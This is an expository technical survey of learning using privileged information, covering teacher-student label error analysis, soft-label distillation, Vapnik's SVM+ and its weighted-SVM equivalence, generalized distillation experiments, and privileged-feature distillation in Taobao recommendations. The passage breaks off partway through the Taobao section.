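# Learning using privileged information, and supervision in which only the teacher sees extra evidence

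## What the teacher sees, what the student sees, and what labels can carry

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples paired with answers, which practitioners call labels. The person or system that supplies the labels is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The teacher and student often work from different evidence. For example, a doctor may use biopsy reports to mark tumours on breast scans, while the model trained on those marks gets only the scans as input.

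In *A Data Set and Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Masses* (Buda, Saha and colleagues, 2021), a Duke University study, two radiologists drew boxes around biopsied masses in three-dimensional mammograms while looking at each case's radiology and pathology reports. The detection model learned from the images and boxes, without the reports. The team also excluded 42 cancer studies in which the tumour showed up only on special close-up views, so that no box would mark something missing from the model's images. The annotators in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, another mammography project, also had access to ultrasound, biopsy and surgical reports.

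The student input, X, is everything the student sees about an example, in training and in use. The teacher also has extra evidence, Z, which the student will not have in use. Y is the truth about the example, L is the label the teacher writes down, and e is the teacher's error, so L = Y + e.

Z can enter the training in two different ways. The older theory is learning using privileged information, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vapnik introduced. In Vapnik and Izmailov's *Learning Using Privileged Information* (2015), the training data are triplets of X, Z and a label, and the training algorithm uses all three. Z is called privileged because the finished model has only X. In one example, the model predicts a patient's outcome three weeks after surgery from what doctors know beforehand. Hospital records of earlier patients also list complications during the operation, and the algorithm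 can use those in training. In another example, the student classifies biopsy images, and Z is a pathologist's written impression of each image. The theory assumes the labels are correct and concerns how much Z can speed up the search for the best rule on X. An early method for this was SVM+, Vapnik's support vector machine with a teacher's hints.

In the reversed setting, the algorithm has no access to Z. The teacher uses Z to make a judgment, and Z affects the student only by changing L. L can be wrong, sometimes because of Z.

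| | Learning using privileged information | Reversed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses Z | The training algorithm | Only the teacher, when labeling |
| Are the labels assumed correct? | Yes | No |
| What the student receives | X, Z and correct labels in training; X in use | X and the teacher's labels in training; X in use |

### Learnable and unlearnable error

Suppose the student minimizes squared loss, the average squared difference between its prediction and the label. Suppose also that it has as many examples as it needs and is flexible enough to fit any function of X. Among all the examples that share one value of X, the number with the smallest average squared distance from the labels is their mean. Training therefore converges to that mean, written E[L|X]. Since L = Y + e, it splits in two:

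E[L|X] = E[Y|X] + b(X), where b(X) = E[e|X].

The first term is the best possible prediction of the truth from X. The second, b(X), is the learnable error, the part of the teacher's error that is predictable from X. The remainder, e − b(X), is the unlearnable error, which averages to zero at every X and acts as noise for the student.

If a radiologist rates every dense breast too high, the student can learn that error because density shows on the scan. If the radiologist instead overreacts to family history, rating some patients too high and others too low, the errors average out as long as the scan carries no trace of family history. But if family history only ever raises the rating, the average increase becomes part of b(X), and the student learns a constant upward shift without seeing its cause.

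How far off is the student from the truth? On one example it misses by Y − E[L|X], which equals (Y − E[Y|X]) − b(X). Squaring and averaging gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term vanishes, because at any fixed X the bracket averages to zero while b(X) stays the same. So

student's error = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[b(X)²].

Var(Y|X) is the variance of the truth among examples that look identical to the student. No rule on X can remove it. The teacher misses by e, which is b(X) plus the unlearnable remainder, and by the same argument

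teacher's error = E[b(X)²] + E[Var(e|X)].

Now imagine a second student that gets Z along with X and trains on the same labels. If X and Z together fix the label, this student can reproduce every label exactly, and it ends up with the teacher's error. (A teacher who contradicts itself on identical evidence leaves even this student something to average away.) Both students carry E[b(X)²], so it cancels from the comparison, and withholding Z helps exactly when

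E[Var(e|X)] > E[Var(Y|X)].

For example, suppose Y is the severity of a tumour on a scale from 0 to 1. Among scans that look alike, the true severity is 0.2 above or below their average, equally often, which gives a variance of 0.04. The teacher rates everything 0.1 too high, so E[b(X)²] is 0.01. Each rating is also off by another 0.3, up or down, for reasons the scan does not show, which gives a variance of 0.09. The student's error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The teacher's is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and a student with the reports would have copied it. If the teacher were more careful and the unlearnable error had a variance of 0.02, the teacher's error would be 0.03, lower than the student's 0.05.

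Because e = L − Y, the criterion is equivalent to E[Var(L|X)] > 2E[Cov(L,Y|X)]. This means the student is better off without Z if, among scans that look alike, a one-point difference in the label goes with an average difference of less than half a point in the truth. In the tumour example, with the teacher's errors independent of the severity, the average difference in the truth is about 0.31 of a point. With a perfect teacher it is a full point, so withholding Z from the student can only hurt. A teacher who ignores Z gives identical labels to identical scans, so both sides of the condition are zero.

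Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive the same comparison more generally, for students whose training amounts to a projection, meaning that the student reproduces whatever part of the labels it can represent and drops the rest. Its gain over the teacher is the error it drops minus the part of the truth it cannot represent. Averaging over all examples with the same X is one such projection. They also show that the teacher's accuracy alone does not determine the student's. They construct two cases in which the teacher has the same average squared error, 5, and which differ only in the direction of the large errors. The student ends with an error of 6 when it can represent that direction and 3 when it cannot.

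Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student that can represent the truth exactly beats its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the teacher's labels. They were studying weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) points out that the stronger model could instead learn to imitate the supervisor, including its errors.

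### Soft labels and distillation

A label can be hard, naming one class, or soft, giving each class a probability. Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's output probabilities, with or without hard labels. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), which Vapnik co-wrote, treats distillation and privileged information as examples of machines learning from other machines.

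*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method for training a student with a teacher that has extra evidence. The teacher, itself a model, first learns to predict the correct label from X and Z together. Its raw scores are divided by a number called the temperature, and the softmax function converts the results into probabilities, called soft labels. A higher temperature makes these probabilities more even: scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12% at temperature 1, and 62% and 38% at temperature 4. The student gets only X. It minimizes (1 − λ) times its loss on the correct hard labels plus λ times its loss on the soft labels, where λ, the imitation parameter, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the student depends entirely on the teacher's output, as in the reversed setting. At lower values, the correct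 labels help counteract the teacher's errors.

An ideal student eventually learns the same thing from a teacher's soft labels as from hard labels drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. The two kinds of label have the same mean at every X, but the hard labels vary more, so the student needs more of them. This doesn't hold if the teacher reports only its top choice. If it is 60% sure of cancer on every scan of some kind, and so labels them all "cancer", the student learns to be certain that such scans show cancer.

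The averaging result also holds for students that predict probabilities, which usually train on KL divergence rather than squared loss. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best such student matches the teacher's distribution averaged over the hidden evidence, and is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. The remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's choice and the hidden evidence, which is how much Z would help predict the teacher's choice once X is known. Because this loss measures distance from the teacher, it also counts against the student for differing where the teacher misread Z, even though the student is right not to copy those mistakes.

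### When the student has to choose

Many tasks require choosing a class, and choices behave differently from averages. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct inputs and two possible classes, and X determines the correct class for each input. Each input appears many times in training with different extra evidence, and a labeler who sees that evidence is right 80% of the time. For each input, the student picks the most common label.

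If the errors fall evenly, each input has 80% correct labels and the student's top choice is right on all 1,000 inputs. If the labeler instead gets 80% of the labels wrong on 250 long inputs, perhaps because it skims long documents, and none wrong on the other 750, it still scores 80% overall. But the student picks the wrong class for every long input and scores 75%, below its teacher. In a third case, half the inputs have 40% wrong labels and the rest have none. The student's top choice is still right on every input, but on the first half it gives the correct answer a probability of only 60% when it should be certain.

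| Where the wrong 20% of labels fall | Student's top choice is right | Top choice agrees with the labels | Squared error of the student's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |
| 80% of labels on 250 inputs | 75% | 95% | 0.16 |
| 40% of labels on 500 inputs | 100% | 80% | 0.08 |

The labeler's squared error is 0.20 in every row, so the student's probabilities always have a lower squared error than the labels, as the criterion predicts when X determines the true class. In the middle row, the student assigns 80% probability to the wrong class on long inputs, so the final step of picking the most probable class gives the wrong answer on every one of them.

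The agreement column runs in the opposite order to accuracy, with the least accurate student agreeing with its teacher most. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) derives the ceiling on agreement for a student that learns which measurement to take next from a teacher that also knows the correct answer. The same student input can go with several different teacher actions, so a deterministic student can do no better than pick the most probable one. A better architecture does not raise this ceiling. High agreement means that the teacher's labels are predictable from X, which is useful only if the labels are also correct.

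Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the general condition under which wrong labels leave the best classifier unchanged. When X determines the truth, the error rate at each input has to stay below one half. When X leaves the truth uncertain, a much lower error rate can change the best classifier. Suppose 60% of the scans with a certain appearance are cancers, and the teacher misses 30% of the cancers but raises no false alarms. The teacher then mislabels only 18% of those scans, but because just 42% get the label "cancer", the student classifies all of them as clear.

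Chest X-rays provide an example close to the long-input case. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 studies from the images alone, and another group labeled the same studies from the written reports. The two sets of labels reached an F1 score of 69% on whether a study was abnormal at all (F1 combines the share of abnormal studies caught with the share of "abnormal" labels that were right). Most disagreements arose because the doctor who wrote the report knew why the patient was there and left out what had no bearing on it, such as old age-related changes or the leads and catheters of ongoing treatment. The report labels included 43% of the foreign bodies and devices that the image readers marked, and 11% of the enlarged hearts. A catheter is often easy to see on an X-ray. If the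 image readers are right, a student trained on the report labels would get "absent" as the label for most visible devices and learn to leave them out.

The labels alone cannot show which of these cases applies. According to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), a learner that doesn't know how the errors are distributed can recover the best classifier only when the task has two equally common classes. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisor labels and trained students. In one, a given supervisor's student has a squared error 3 units lower than the supervisor's, and in the other the student's error is 1 unit higher. Telling the two worlds apart requires some examples labeled by a more accurate source.

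### What the idealization omits

Real students have finite data, so the noise never averages out completely. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, study a linear student with d input features, n labels and normally distributed inputs. They show that its error beyond that of the best predictor is exactly the squared bias plus τ²d/(n − d − 1), where τ² is the variance of the labels around their mean at each X. In the tumour example, τ² is 0.13 if the teacher's errors are independent of the severity. With 10 features and 141 labels, the noise adds 0.01 to the error, as much as the teacher's constant bias does. With 1,311 labels the noise adds 0.001, while the bias still adds 0.01.

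Real outcomes are noisy too, so a teacher with steadier labels can be the better source when data are scarce. This advantage disappears as the data grow, because the teacher's bias remains. Using 231,521 consumer complaints about credit cards, Sudjianto and Burakov trained one student on a teacher model's probabilities that a complaint would end in monetary relief and another on the actual outcomes. The first student's decision cost matched the teacher's, and the second's was 8% lower.

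Real students are also less flexible than the derivation assumes, which has mixed effects. Sudjianto and Burakov show that a student confined to a fixed set of features inherits only the part of the teacher's bias that those features can express, and the rest adds noise to its training targets. But inflexibility can also make random label noise cause lasting error. Cannings and his co-authors randomly flipped 30% of the labels in a task where one class made up 90% of the examples. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, performed well as the data grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that each class has a bell-shaped distribution, kept a performance gap that more data did not close.

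A student can also be too flexible. A large model may memorize its training labels, and then the label errors don't average out on those examples. For example, a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the single closest label would be right 80% of the time in the 1,000-input task with evenly spread errors, the same as the labeler. A vote among 11 labels for the same input would be right about 98.8% of the time. Cannings and colleagues likewise found that, for nearest neighbours in general, noise does the most harm when few neighbours vote and fairly little when the number of neighbours grows with the data. In a post on weak-to-strong generalization, the research group EleutherAI notes that memorizing single labels is a different failure from learning the teacher's habits, which carry over to new test examples. The post adds that some students in the original experiments fit their supervisor too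 closely late in training, and their accuracy against the truth began to fall.

A student that never receives Z can still predict part of it from X. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*, took labels for tumour tissue that lights up after an injection of contrast dye, and trained models on scans from before the injection. On 1,109 test studies, the best model detected such tissue with a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, which is the average of its accuracy on patients with the tissue and on patients without it. Eleven radiologists who looked at the same kind of scans reached 71.7% by majority vote on 564 of those studies. So a good deal of what the dye reveals was predictable from the plain scans, including some that specialists missed. A student can learn a teacher's mistakes in the same way, if something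 on the contrast scan misleads the teacher and the plain scan hints at it. The formulas allow for this, since b(X) includes whatever X predicts by any route, so an error isn't necessarily noise just because its cause lies in Z.

In the extreme case, X determines Z completely. *ViCuR* (2026), which studies models that take images as input, calls this recoverable privilege. The teacher gets a visual cue that is already present in the student's image, so the student lacks no information, although it still has to learn to extract the cue. If the teacher is also consistent, the label is a function of X, and an ideal student reproduces the teacher's labels exactly and has the same error.

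## Vapnik's support vector machine with a teacher's hints

Even when every label is correct, a student may need many examples to find the best rule on X. SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006, uses the teacher's extra evidence to reduce that number. It extends the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes.

### Margins and slack

A support vector machine (SVM) gives each example a score, ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the sum of its features x weighted by w, plus a constant b. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the simplest case, some choice of w and b gives every training example in class +1 a score of at least 1 and every training example in class −1 a score of at most −1. The margin, which is the strip between the scores −1 and +1, then contains no training examples. Its width is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the smallest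 weights give the widest margin.

Most real data don't separate this cleanly. The soft-margin SVM therefore allows each training example i some slack, ξᵢ, which is the amount by which its score falls short of 1 on the correct side. A positive example with a score of 0.4 has a slack of 0.6: the SVM classifies it correctly, but it lies inside the margin. A positive example with a score of −0.5 has a slack of 1.5 and ends up in the wrong class. With yᵢ for the label, the algorithm minimizes

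½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The constant C sets the price of slack relative to a wide margin.

Slack makes learning slower, at least in the theoretical guarantees. If n training examples separate cleanly, the bound on the error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Otherwise, the bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks only as 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference by comparing 320 examples at the fast rate with 100,000 at the slow one. They suspect the cause is the number of unknowns the algorithm has to estimate. In the separable case it estimates only the weights, but in the other case it also estimates one slack per example, so it always has more unknowns than examples.

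### From an oracle to SVM+

To support this guess, they imagine an oracle that reveals the slack each training example would have under the best rule. Suppose the best rule gives some positive example a score of −0.5. With little data, an ordinary SVM can't determine whether this example is an exception or a sign that the boundary should move. The oracle reports a slack of 1.5, so the algorithm only requires that example to score at least −0.5. The best rule meets every such requirement, which makes the problem behave like a separable one. The algorithm finds the smallest weights that meet them all, and its error exceeds the best rule's by an amount of order 1/n.

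No real teacher knows these slacks, but a teacher may know something that predicts them. Vapnik writes x* for the hint about an example, which is its value of Z. SVM+ models slack as a linear function of the hint, ξ = ⟨w*, x*⟩ + b*, and fits this function together with the classification rule. It minimizes

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (⟨w*, xᵢ*⟩ + b*)

subject to yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 − (⟨w*, xᵢ*⟩ + b*) and ⟨w*, xᵢ*⟩ + b* ≥ 0.

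The first term favours a wide margin, as before. The second, whose strength γ controls, keeps the slack function simple. The last penalises the total slack; without it, the algorithm could relax the requirement for every example. The constraint links the two functions by letting an example fall short of the required score by at most the slack computed from its hint. With 21 hint features, the slack function has 22 unknowns however many examples there are.

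Both functions can also use kernels, which measure the similarity of two examples and allow curved boundaries. The finished rule is then

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where K is the kernel on the student input and αᵢ is the influence of training example i. The hints help determine the αᵢ and b during training, but the rule itself contains no x*.

### When the fast rate holds

SVM+ doesn't reach the oracle's rate automatically. Vapnik and Garg (2013), in *COS 511*, the notes of a lecture Vapnik gave at Princeton, state the guarantee. Leaving out logarithms, the student's error rate is at most

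P(predicted slack > 1) + O((h + h*)/n).

Here h is the VC dimension of the possible classification rules, and h* is the VC dimension of the possible slack functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination.

The second part of the bound shrinks at the fast rate, but the first also depends on the data, because the algorithm has to learn the slack function. According to Vapnik and Izmailov, that estimate converges at the slow rate, √(h*/n), in standard situations. The overall rate improves only if the teacher's hints are unusually good, meaning that some simple function of them comes close to the oracle's slacks and the algorithm can find it quickly. In *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) made the speed-up conditional on the space of hints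 in the same way for a more general method, Privileged ERM. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data.

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, examined how simple the hints have to be. In their version, one function predicts the class from X, and a second uses the hint to decide whether to ignore the example. The algorithm, Privileged ERM, chooses the pair of functions that leaves the fewest training examples either ignored or misclassified. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the two separate dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato disproved this with two sets of functions, each of dimension d, whose combined dimension is 3d. They then derived correct bounds and found that Privileged ERM can have a better guarantee than a student that ignores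 the hints only if h* is at most about 2.25 times h.

For example, a linear rule on 15 features has a VC dimension of 16. The limit then allows linear functions of roughly 35 hint features. This rules out many hints people would like to use, such as a high-resolution photograph for a student that gets a blurry one. The guarantee also doesn't improve when some rule on X already fits all the training labels, because there is no slack to explain.

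These limits apply to worst-case guarantees for algorithms that minimize the number of errors exactly. SVM+ minimizes slack, which is easier to compute but lets extreme outliers strongly affect the boundary. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that hints could still help such methods by identifying the outliers. Their result therefore removes a general reason to expect gains from rich hints, but it doesn't contradict experiments in which gains appeared.

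### Proteins, time series and poems

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, tested SVM+ with three kinds of hint. In the protein task, the student decides from a protein's amino-acid sequence which of two superfamilies (groups of evolutionarily related proteins) it belongs to. The hint is the protein's three-dimensional structure, which is slow and difficult to determine. Vapnik, in *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, a set of lecture slides, tallies 77 comparisons with an ordinary SVM. SVM+ brought no improvement in 11 of them. It reduced the error rate by a factor of up to 1.25 in 15 cases, between 1.25 and 2.5 in 29, and more than 2.5 in 22. The slides also give error rates for 30 pairs of superfamilies, including these:

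| Pair of superfamilies | SVM on sequences | SVM+ | SVM on 3D structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| b.30.5 and b.80.1 | 43.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| a.118.1 and e.8.1 | 22.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| c.55.1 and c.55.3 | 45.1% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| b.18.1 and c.55.1 | 36.2% | 36.2% | 0% |
| Average of the 30 pairs | 20.1% | 12.4% | 1.3% |

On average, SVM+ closed about 41% of the gap between a student trained on sequences alone and one that also has the structures at test time. The fourth row shows that a hint can determine the class perfectly and still not help. This is because SVM+ uses the structure to predict which sequences will be hard to classify, not to predict the class itself, and a structure can be uninformative about that difficulty.

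The labels in this task came from the same evidence as the hints. Human experts build the protein hierarchy according to 3D structure, as Gavrilov (2012) notes in *SVM+*, a summary of the 2009 paper. The ordinary SVM was therefore already learning from a teacher who had seen Z, as in the reversed setting, except that the labels were correct by definition. With the available data, the student trained on those labels had an average error of 20.1%. Giving Z directly to the training algorithm reduced the error to 12.4%.

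The time-series task used the Mackey-Glass equation, a standard source of irregular but predictable curves. Its rate of change depends on the value some time earlier. The student sees the four latest values and predicts whether the series will be higher or lower at a set future time. The hint is the two values just before that time and the two just after it. The student has to extrapolate, but with the hint the problem is to fill in a point between known ones.

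In the best-known test, the student tells handwritten 5s from 8s in images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Natalia Pavlovich, a professor of Russian poetry, wrote short poems about 100 of these digits. One 5 seemed "ready to rush forward and attack somebody". She graded every digit on 21 attributes drawn from the poems, such as aggressiveness from 0 to 2 and stability from 0 to 3, and these grades were the hints. According to Nautilus' *Teaching Me Softly* (2013), a second set of descriptions, written in terms of yin and yang, worked about equally well. The labels "5" and "8" were correct throughout. Vapnik wasn't certain that the hints also had to be right, though consistency seemed to matter.

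The same article suggests that 300 examples might now be enough where 100,000 were needed before. Those figures match the theoretical rates. The experiment used only 100 training digits, so it could not have measured a reduction of that size.

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM*, repeated the digit experiment 100 times with random subsets of the training digits and obtained error rates similar to the original ones for both SVM and SVM+. But they describe the set-up as idealized, because it uses a separate validation set large enough to make the choice of each method's settings close to optimal. This especially helps SVM+, which has four settings to tune, while an ordinary SVM has two. A user with only 100 labeled digits in total couldn't tune SVM+ nearly as well.

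### Hints as weights on examples

Lapin, Hein and Schiele also compared SVM+ with the weighted SVM to work out what the hints contribute to the final rule. The weighted SVM is an older method that uses no hints and gives each example its own penalty for slack, replacing C Σ ξᵢ with Σ cᵢξᵢ. They proved that for every SVM+ solution there are weights cᵢ with which a weighted SVM finds the same rule, except possibly for the constant b.

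The reason is that the two methods limit the influence of each training example differently. In an ordinary SVM, the influence αᵢ can't exceed C. In SVM+, the limit is C plus an adjustment that depends on the hints. These adjustments add up to zero, so the hints redistribute a fixed total of permitted influence among the examples. Hints such as poems or protein structures may contain a lot of information, but their effect on the rule is equivalent to that of one number per example.

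The converse isn't true, because SVM+ can produce only some sets of weights. If hᵢ is the slack of example i under the final rule, the weights have to satisfy

Σ cᵢhᵢ / Σ cᵢ ≥ (1/n) Σ hᵢ.

In words, the weighted average slack is at least as large as the plain average, so hard examples get extra weight overall.

Three points are enough to show what this excludes. They have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, labels +1, −1 and +1, and weights 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM finds the rule 3 − 2x, which classifies the first two points correctly with no slack. The third point, which has the lowest weight, gets a score of −3 and a slack of 4. The weighted average slack is 8/12, or about 0.67, and the plain average is 4/3, or about 1.33. Because the weighted average is lower, no hints or settings can make SVM+ return this rule, even though a teacher might naturally recommend giving up on an untrustworthy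 example. The restriction matters less in larger data sets with many easy examples, because SVM+ can satisfy the inequality by taking weight away from those examples, which don't affect the boundary anyway.

Hints are still needed despite the equivalence, because the matching weights come from the SVM+ solution, which takes hints to find. But the equivalence suggests that weights from other sources could work too. Lapin, Hein and Schiele tried two sources. The first was additional labeled examples. On simulated data and a set of spam emails, a weighted SVM that trained on one third of the data and learned its weights from the rest roughly matched an ordinary SVM that trained on two thirds. Good weights can therefore make up for a smaller training set, but this method saves no labels overall because learning the weights also uses them.

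They then asked three people to rate how clearly each blurred digit was a 5 or an 8, and computed weights from the average ratings. The weights helped when there were few training digits, but the benefit faded as the number grew. After they enlarged the training set ninefold by shifting every digit one pixel in each direction, the weighted SVM did at least as well as an ordinary SVM at every training size and came fairly close to SVM+, which used the 21 poetic attributes.

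If the hints matter only through the weights, their content might not matter at all. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) tested this in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* by replacing the hints with randomly generated features, which did as well as the real hints. Random numbers carry no information about which examples are hard, so the real hints contributed nothing specific in those tests.

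Random hints do no harm when the kernel is flexible, because any features that differ from one example to the next allow the slack function to take almost any value on each of them. The algorithm can then set every slack separately, as an ordinary SVM does. Gavrilov describes the same fallback as γ approaches zero, when SVM+ discards the hints and returns the ordinary SVM solution.

This control affects how much we can conclude when SVM+ outperforms SVM. A small improvement could come from the extra settings and a generous validation set. A fall from 43.3% to 6.7%, as for one of the protein pairs, is much harder to explain that way. Shuffling the structures among the proteins and training again would test this directly. In 2024, researchers ran newer methods on four real-world data sets and also saw no gain from privileged information.

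### Transferring features instead of weights

Vapnik and Izmailov proposed a second mechanism, knowledge transfer, that can convey more than a weight for each example. The algorithm first trains a classifier on the hints alone. It then breaks this classifier into a few component functions, each of which measures a hint's similarity to a reference hint. Next, it fits a regression to predict each component's value from X. Finally, it trains the student on these predicted values, with or without the original features. In use, the student computes the predictions from X, so it still needs no hints.

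The approach depends on each component being easier to learn than the whole answer. If the classifier on the hints is linear, its only component is its own score. Predicting that score from X is generally about as hard as the original problem, so Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement in that case. Generalized distillation, a later method, does train the student on the privileged classifier's overall output, using soft labels.

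Their test used aerial video, with the student looking for targets in footage from a low-resolution, wide-view camera that gives 15 features per snapshot. The hints are 116 features from a high-resolution camera that covers too little ground for routine use. The researchers trained on between 64 and 192 snapshots, with 50 random subsets of each size, and gave the student the 15 original features plus predictions of all 116 hint features. The benefit grew with the amount of data. At 192 snapshots, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between an SVM on the student's features and an SVM on the hints. The SVM on the hints made half as many errors as the student with transferred features. These figures imply that transfer cut the student's error rate roughly in half.

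Each regression estimates the average value of a component among examples with the same X. This averaging removes any detail from the high-resolution camera that can't be predicted from the wide view, just as it removes unlearnable error from a teacher's labels. The student gains a better description of what is already in X. This helps most when X is complicated and data are scarce, since a student with enough correct labels could learn the same features on its own.

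### What happens when labels are wrong

Vapnik's theory assumes the labels are correct, so a bad teacher can give the student useless hints but not wrong answers.

SVM+ treats a clear 5 mislabeled "8" the same way as a badly written 8, because slack measures the distance between an example's score and what its label requires. If the hint helps identify mislabeled examples, the algorithm can allow for them. Sharoni and Sabato mention labels from crowd workers, where privileged information could reveal which labels are reliable. Labeling errors mostly can't be learned from X, and with enough data many would average out anyway. As with hard examples, the hint reduces the number of labels the student needs.

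Hints give much less protection against learnable error. If a radiologist labels every dense breast as suspicious, a rule that makes the same mistake can fit all those labels without slack. The hints might include a pathology report that contradicts the radiologist, but SVM+ uses the report only to predict slack, and here there is none to predict. The algorithm therefore doesn't reduce the weight of these examples, and the student learns the error.

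## Distilling a teacher that saw extra features

SVM+ converts hints into slack, so it works only for support vector machines. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou, Schölkopf and Vapnik proposed generalized distillation, which converts the hints into a second set of labels and works for any classifier that outputs probabilities.

### Blending hard and soft labels

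As in the usual method described earlier, a teacher model first learns to predict the correct label y, but here from the hint x* alone. It then gives each training example the soft label

s = σ(f_t(x*)/T),

where f_t(x*) is the teacher's list of raw scores, one per class, T is the temperature and σ is the softmax function. The student, which gets only x, minimizes the average of

(1 − λ) ℓ(y, σ(f(x))) + λ ℓ(s, σ(f(x))).

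Here f(x) is the student's list of scores, and ℓ(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities q match the target p.

The temperature matters most when the teacher is confident. Suppose the teacher scores a blurred digit 10 for "8", 4 for "3" and 0 for "1". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and almost 0%, so the student learns little except that the digit is an 8. At temperature 4 they are 77%, 17% and 6%, and the student also learns that this 8 looks more like a 3 than a 1.

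Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the imitation parameter λ blends the true label y and the teacher's soft label s into one target, (1 − λ)y + λs. If a biopsy is cancerous and the teacher predicts a 62% probability of cancer, a student with λ = 0.5 trains towards 81%. Blending also limits the damage from a bad teacher, because if the soft labels are off by b(X) on average, an ideal student is off by only λb(X).

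Lopez-Paz and his co-authors justify the method by comparing how fast the student and teacher learn. They assume that a student learning alone approaches the true function at the slow rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and that a teacher with a better description of each example approaches it at the fast rate of 1/n. They also assume that the student approaches the teacher at a rate of 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. Distillation then has a better guarantee than learning alone if the teacher's rule is simple and accurate, α is above ½, and the student can imitate the teacher closely. They believe α is usually above ½, because a soft label carries more information than a hard one, but they don't prove it.

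### Four synthetic experiments

They simulated four kinds of hint. In each simulation, the student had 50 features and trained on 200 examples. T and λ were both 1, so the distilled student trained on soft labels alone. The accuracies below are on 10,000 test examples.

| Hint | Model that also has the hint in use | Plain student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels: the exact distance to the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% |
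| Clean features: a noise-free copy of the student's input | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Relevant features: the three that determine the label | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Relevant features that differ from example to example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the experiment that uses clean labels as the hint, the true boundary depends on a weighted sum of all 50 features, and random noise flips between 4% and 5% of the training labels. The plain student must estimate 50 weights from 200 labels, some of which are wrong. The hint is the weighted sum, so the teacher must estimate only one weight and a constant.

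All the models are logistic regressions, so the logarithm of the predicted odds is a weighted sum of the inputs. The log-odds of each soft label are therefore an exact weighted sum of the student's own features. Each soft label gives the student one equation for its 50 weights and its constant, and 200 equations are more than enough to find these 51 unknowns.

In the experiment with relevant features, only three of the 50 features affect the label, and 200 examples are too few for the plain student to rule out the other 47. The teacher gets only the three relevant features, so its soft labels don't vary with the rest. In both successful experiments, the hint is a function of X that the student could have found with more data.

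When the hint is the clean features, the student's input is those features plus an equal amount of independent noise. Even the best rule for such an input is right only 75% of the time, so the student can't match the teacher's 90%. The soft labels depend on the clean features, which the student can't recover exactly from its noisy ones. Lopez-Paz and his co-authors don't consider the rise from 68% to 70% statistically significant.

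In the last experiment, the three relevant features changed at random from example to example. X contained their values but didn't identify them. Even with the true weights, a linear rule on all 50 features would have been right only about 57% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement.

The successful hints substitute for data, so they should help less as data accumulate. This happened in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the hint was the full image and the student saw a version reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Distillation helped with 300 training examples, and the benefit shrank as the training set grew.

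A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, added unlabeled examples. The teacher learned from 300 labeled clean images, and the student learned from noisy versions. Distilling on those 300 images alone did not improve the student, but the student improved significantly when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the whole training set of 50,000 images.

### Clicks and purchases at Taobao

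Online shops have far more data than these experiments used, and they record many things too late to use in a prediction. In *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) applied distillation to two models on Alibaba's shopping platform.

One model estimates how likely a user is to buy an item after clicking on it. Strong clues include how long the user stays on the item's page and whether they read the comments or message the seller, but the model has to rank items before any click happens. The other model estimates how likely a user is to click, and screens about 100,000 candidate items within milliseconds. Its extra features, such as the user's recent clicks in the item's category, are available at that point but take too long to compute for every candidate. In a simulation on a personal computer, scoring 100,000 items took 90 seconds with such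 features and 0.1 seconds without them.

Xu and colleagues changed generalized distillation by giving the teacher the ordinary features as well as the privileged ones, and called this privileged features distillation. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

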